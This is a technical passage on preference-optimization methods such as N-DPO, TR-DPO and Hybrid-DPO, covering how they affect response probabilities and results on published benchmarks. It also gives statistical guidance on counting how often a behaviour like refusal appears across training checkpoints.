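With λ = 0.5, the mixture never falls below half the reference probability. Suppressing the rejected response can therefore widen the margin by at most β ln 2, or about 0.07 when β = 0.1. Any further increase must come from the chosen response.

Cho and colleagues prove that if the loss on a single pair falls at every step, the chosen response keeps at least a fraction 1 − λ of its reference probability. With λ = 0.5, its log-probability can fall by at most 0.69 nats, far less than it fell for the chosen refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiment. This condition may not hold for every pair in a real dataset, because the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises. The bound also applies only to the exact wording of the chosen response, not to the behaviour it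 shows.

On IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.3% with Bounded-DPO, 73.5% with a likelihood term, 72.7% with DPO and 72.5% with DPO-Positive. Each result comes from one run on 541 instructions, so differences of one or two points could be due to chance.

### Keeping the pair's total probability

Displacement moves probability from both responses in a pair to text outside the data. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, penalise any change in the pair's total:

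$$\lambda \left(\log \frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \bar\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x) + \bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)^2$$

Here π̄ is e raised to the average log-probability per token, or the probability of a typical token. In the worked pair, the total is 0.536 under the reference model and 0.524 under the policy, so the penalty is only 0.0005λ. If every token's log-probability fell by another 10 nats, the penalty would be about 100λ, but SimPO's loss would not change.

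They added the penalty to a length-normalised DPO and to SimPO, giving N-DPO and N-SimPO, and trained three models on UltraFeedback. In each cell below, the first figure is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, and the second is the average change in points on seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks:

| Training | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
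| None | 18.2% / – | 18.8% / – | 4.5% / – |
| DPO | 23.7% / −2.8 | 21.7% / −3.3 | 9.0% / −1.6 |
| N-DPO | 25.5% / −1.0 | 25.0% / +3.0 | 9.9% / +0.7 |
| SimPO | 26.3% / −3.3 | 26.7% / +1.1 | 5.2% / −0.7 |
| N-SimPO | 26.1% / −3.4 | 25.5% / +3.7 | 8.7% / −4.8 |
| DPO with SFT term | 20.1% / +3.9 | 4.1% / +0.5 | 2.7% / −4.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 18.2% / +0.8 | 15.9% / +1.4 | 4.4% / +1.3 |

N-DPO improved on DPO in every cell. The paper describes N-DPO's gain in win rate on Llama as more than 20%, but the reported figures give 15%. N-SimPO's results were mixed. On OLMo, it had a higher win rate than SimPO but lost four more benchmark points than SimPO did. The likelihood term's result on Llama is far below the untrained model's, which suggests poor settings for that run. The penalty also adds a hyperparameter to tune.

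Im and colleagues also found that after DPO on Llama, most tokens' log-probabilities had changed by less than 2.5 nats, but the token that fell most in each response had typically dropped by about 10 nats. A few tokens can therefore account for much of a response's displacement.

### Single-token collapse despite these changes

In the driving experiment by Li and colleagues, a likelihood term, N-DPO and DPO-Positive all failed to stop one token from dominating in Llama-2. With N-DPO, one rare token received 78% of the probability that other tokens lost, and 18% of samples were degenerate. With DPO-Positive, the figures were 81% and 24%. In a separate test, a penalty on the overall size of the token scores also failed, and about 65% of the lost probability went to one token.

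This is probably because the chosen response alone can satisfy all three methods. In the worked pair, N-DPO's penalty is zero if the typical chosen token's probability rises from 0.307 to 0.536 while the typical rejected token's falls to zero. Li and colleagues measured where probability went at positions in rejected responses, and none of the three methods protects those positions. The test was harsh, since the model had not been through SFT and the training was long. Penalising the shared offset directly did prevent this collapse.

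### Updating the reference model

DPO normally measures change against a fixed reference model. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduces TR-DPO, which updates the reference during training. It either blends some of the policy's parameters into the reference at every step (a soft update) or replaces the reference with the policy every τ steps (a hard update). The researchers argue that DPO has difficulty reversing a fall in the chosen response's probability once the margin is large, because the loss has flattened out. Updating the reference restores a stronger gradient.

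On Llama-3-Base, soft updates raised DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 18.2% to 27.3%, and hard updates raised it to 27.7%. Results also depend on how often the reference is replaced. On Reddit summaries with Pythia-2.8B, replacing it every 512 steps won 47.4% of comparisons with DPO and lost 42.0%, but replacing it every 64 steps won 30.4% and lost 59.6%.

Resetting the reference model during training may make a behaviour's frequency less steady, even if it improves the answers. If training reaches the optimum before each reset, the same preference multiplies the behaviour's odds again in every round, so k rounds have the same effect as one round with β divided by k. With β = 1 and a 75% preference for the behaviour, a frequency of 1% would rise to 2.9% after one round, 8.3% after two and 21.4% after three. Real runs do not reach the optimum between resets, so this shows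 only the direction of the risk. Gorbatovski and colleagues report better quality at a given KL divergence, but that result does not measure how often a behaviour appears.

### When the reference favours the rejected response

A fixed reference causes a different problem on pairs where it favours the rejected response, because DPO's training signal can weaken before the policy ranks the two responses correctly. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, found that even a SimPO-trained reference model favoured the rejected response in about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs.

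Their Hybrid-DPO treats the reference as neutral on these pairs. With Δ for the chosen response's log-probability minus the rejected one's, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left(\Delta_\theta - \max(0, \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})\right)\right)$$

Hybrid-DPO's short name, HyPO, is also the name of Song and colleagues' unrelated method. Suppose β = 1, the reference gap is −3 and the policy's gap is −1. DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.12, while Hybrid-DPO gives it 0.73.

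Across four settings, Hybrid-DPO's length-controlled win rate was 3.8 to 10.4 points above DPO's. These runs also used a stronger reference model and an extra fixed margin. With both removed, about half of the average gain on the Llama models remained. Training took about as long as with DPO. Yuan and colleagues warn that the method can amplify label noise, because it pushes hard on mislabelled pairs that the reference model had ranked correctly.

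It may also favour long answers. The loss sums log-probabilities over tokens, so the reference model often assigns a rejected response a higher log-probability because it is shorter. In the worked pair, the gap of −60 nats would give a weight of 0.998 at β = 0.1, compared with DPO's 0.525. Pairs in which the longer response was preferred would then dominate training. On Mistral-Instruct, Hybrid-DPO raised the raw win rate by 16.5 points but the length-controlled rate by only 3.8, which would be consistent with longer answers. The other settings do not show this pattern.

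### Sampling new pairs from the current model

In 2024, Fahim Tajwar and colleagues recommended on-policy data for preference training. Pang and colleagues' experiment supports this for mathematics. Accuracy reached 78.0% after two rounds of training, with new solutions sampled from the updated model before the second round. One round with twice as many pairs reached 74.8%, so the improvement did not come only from having more data. Later rounds added less, and accuracy levelled off at 81.6% after the fourth.

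In a 2025 test, Parikh and colleagues found almost no benefit from resampling preference pairs from the current model. When training alternated between SFT and DPO, resampled pairs gave 51.6% on wrong answers and fixed pairs from teachers' material gave 51.4%. Without the alternation, the model trained on resampled pairs was worse at describing the student's error, scoring 49.3% compared with 54.0% for fixed pairs.

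On-policy sampling doesn't guarantee a stable frequency. Format biases still grew with it in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, and the pairs that lowered refusal rates were made from the models' own responses. It probably helps most when a reliable check decides which response is preferred, such as whether the final answer is correct. It also gives the developer new responses before each round, which can be used to measure how often the behaviour appears.

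### Counting the behaviour on both sides

Before training, a developer can run a detector over the preference data and count how often each side shows the behaviour. Suppose that 1,000 pairs about unsafe requests divide as follows:

| | Rejected response refuses | Rejected response complies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen response refuses | 700 | 200 |
| Chosen response complies | 50 | 50 |

Only 250 pairs compare refusing with not refusing, and the refusal is chosen in 80% of them, although refusals make up 90% of all chosen responses. The 700 pairs of two refusals resemble the data that lowered refusal rates in Razin and colleagues' experiment. Their tests support removing such pairs with CHES filtering or replacing them with pairs whose responses clearly differ.

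Making the 200 and 50 cells equal would remove the direct preference for refusing. The frequency could still move, because refusing may correlate with other features that the labels reward. Ties can weaken such correlations, and probe-based filtering can find pairs that directly reward an unwanted behaviour. The data should also include harmless requests where the preferred response complies, so that the model learns when not to refuse. The idea of using these counts to reach a chosen frequency is inferred from the loss and has not been tested.

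### Sampling at each checkpoint

The most direct safeguard is to save checkpoints, sample from each one and count how often the behaviour appears. The first count should come from the model before preference training, and the prompts, sampling settings and detector have to stay the same throughout. Early checkpoints should be close together, because Park and colleagues saw answer length nearly double in the first tenth of a pass through the training data.

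Monitoring should count near opposites of the behaviour and unusable answers as well as the behaviour itself. For refusals, the count should cover refusals and compliance on unsafe requests, refusals of harmless requests, and text that neither refuses nor complies. In Bhatia and colleagues' study, when SimPO made a political stance rarer, the probability shifted to neutral answers, and counting only that stance would have missed the shift.

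Signals inside the model can supplement these counts. Across Li and colleagues' 17 Llama-2 runs, the share of probability that stayed on the original model's ten most likely tokens correlated with the judged win rate at 0.74 for one reward model and 0.87 for the other. In seven of nine closely tracked models, the token that later took over was already among the eight that the offset raised most, up to 1,200 steps before it did so. They found this warning only by looking back at finished runs.

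### How many samples to take

If n samples are independent and the true frequency is p, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96 \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a true rate of 5%, 400 samples give a margin of error of 2.1 percentage points, so most measurements would fall between 3% and 7%. Halving the margin takes four times as many samples. If two checkpoints are each measured on 400 separate samples, the difference between them has a margin of 3 points, so an apparent rise from 5% to 7% could easily be chance. If the behaviour never appears in 400 samples, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%.

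Repeated samples from one prompt are not independent evidence about other prompts, because some prompts elicit the behaviour much more than others do. With m samples per prompt and a correlation ρ between samples from the same prompt, the effective number of samples is n divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For a true rate of 5% and 400 samples in total:

| Prompts × samples per prompt | Correlation | Effective samples | Margin (points) |
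| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 × 1 | – | 400 | ±2.1 |
| 100 × 4 | 0.5 | 160 | ±3.4 |
| 40 × 10 | 0.2 | 143 | ±3.6 |
| 40 × 10 | 0.5 | 73 | ±5.0 |

Adding prompts is therefore usually better than sampling the same ones again. The formula is rough when there are few effective samples, and resampling whole prompts from the results then estimates the error better. When two checkpoints answer the same prompts, comparing them prompt by prompt removes much of the variation between prompts.

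Taking more samples does not correct a detector's errors. A detector that catches 90% of refusals and wrongly flags 3% of other answers would give a refusal rate of 7.4% when the true rate is 5%. Checking a sample of its labels by hand gives an estimate of both error rates.

### Stopping on frequency

Before training, a developer can set an acceptable range for the behaviour's frequency, such as 3% to 8%, and then keep a checkpoint that falls within it and passes a separate test of answer quality. If no checkpoint meets both conditions, the developer needs to change the data or the settings. This rule is inferred from runs in which pair accuracy improved while the output got worse, and it still needs to be tested directly against stopping on accuracy or loss.

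Choosing among many checkpoints introduces a bias. If 20 checkpoints all had a true rate of 5%, and each was measured on 400 independent samples, the lowest measured rate would be about 3% by chance. The developer should therefore measure the selected checkpoint again on new prompts.

Repeating the whole run with different seeds also matters, because a precise measurement of one model does little to predict the frequency in the next run. If the frequency varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, averaging three runs gives the true average to within about 7.5 points, and averaging five gives it to within about 3.7. These margins apply even if the frequency in each run is measured perfectly.
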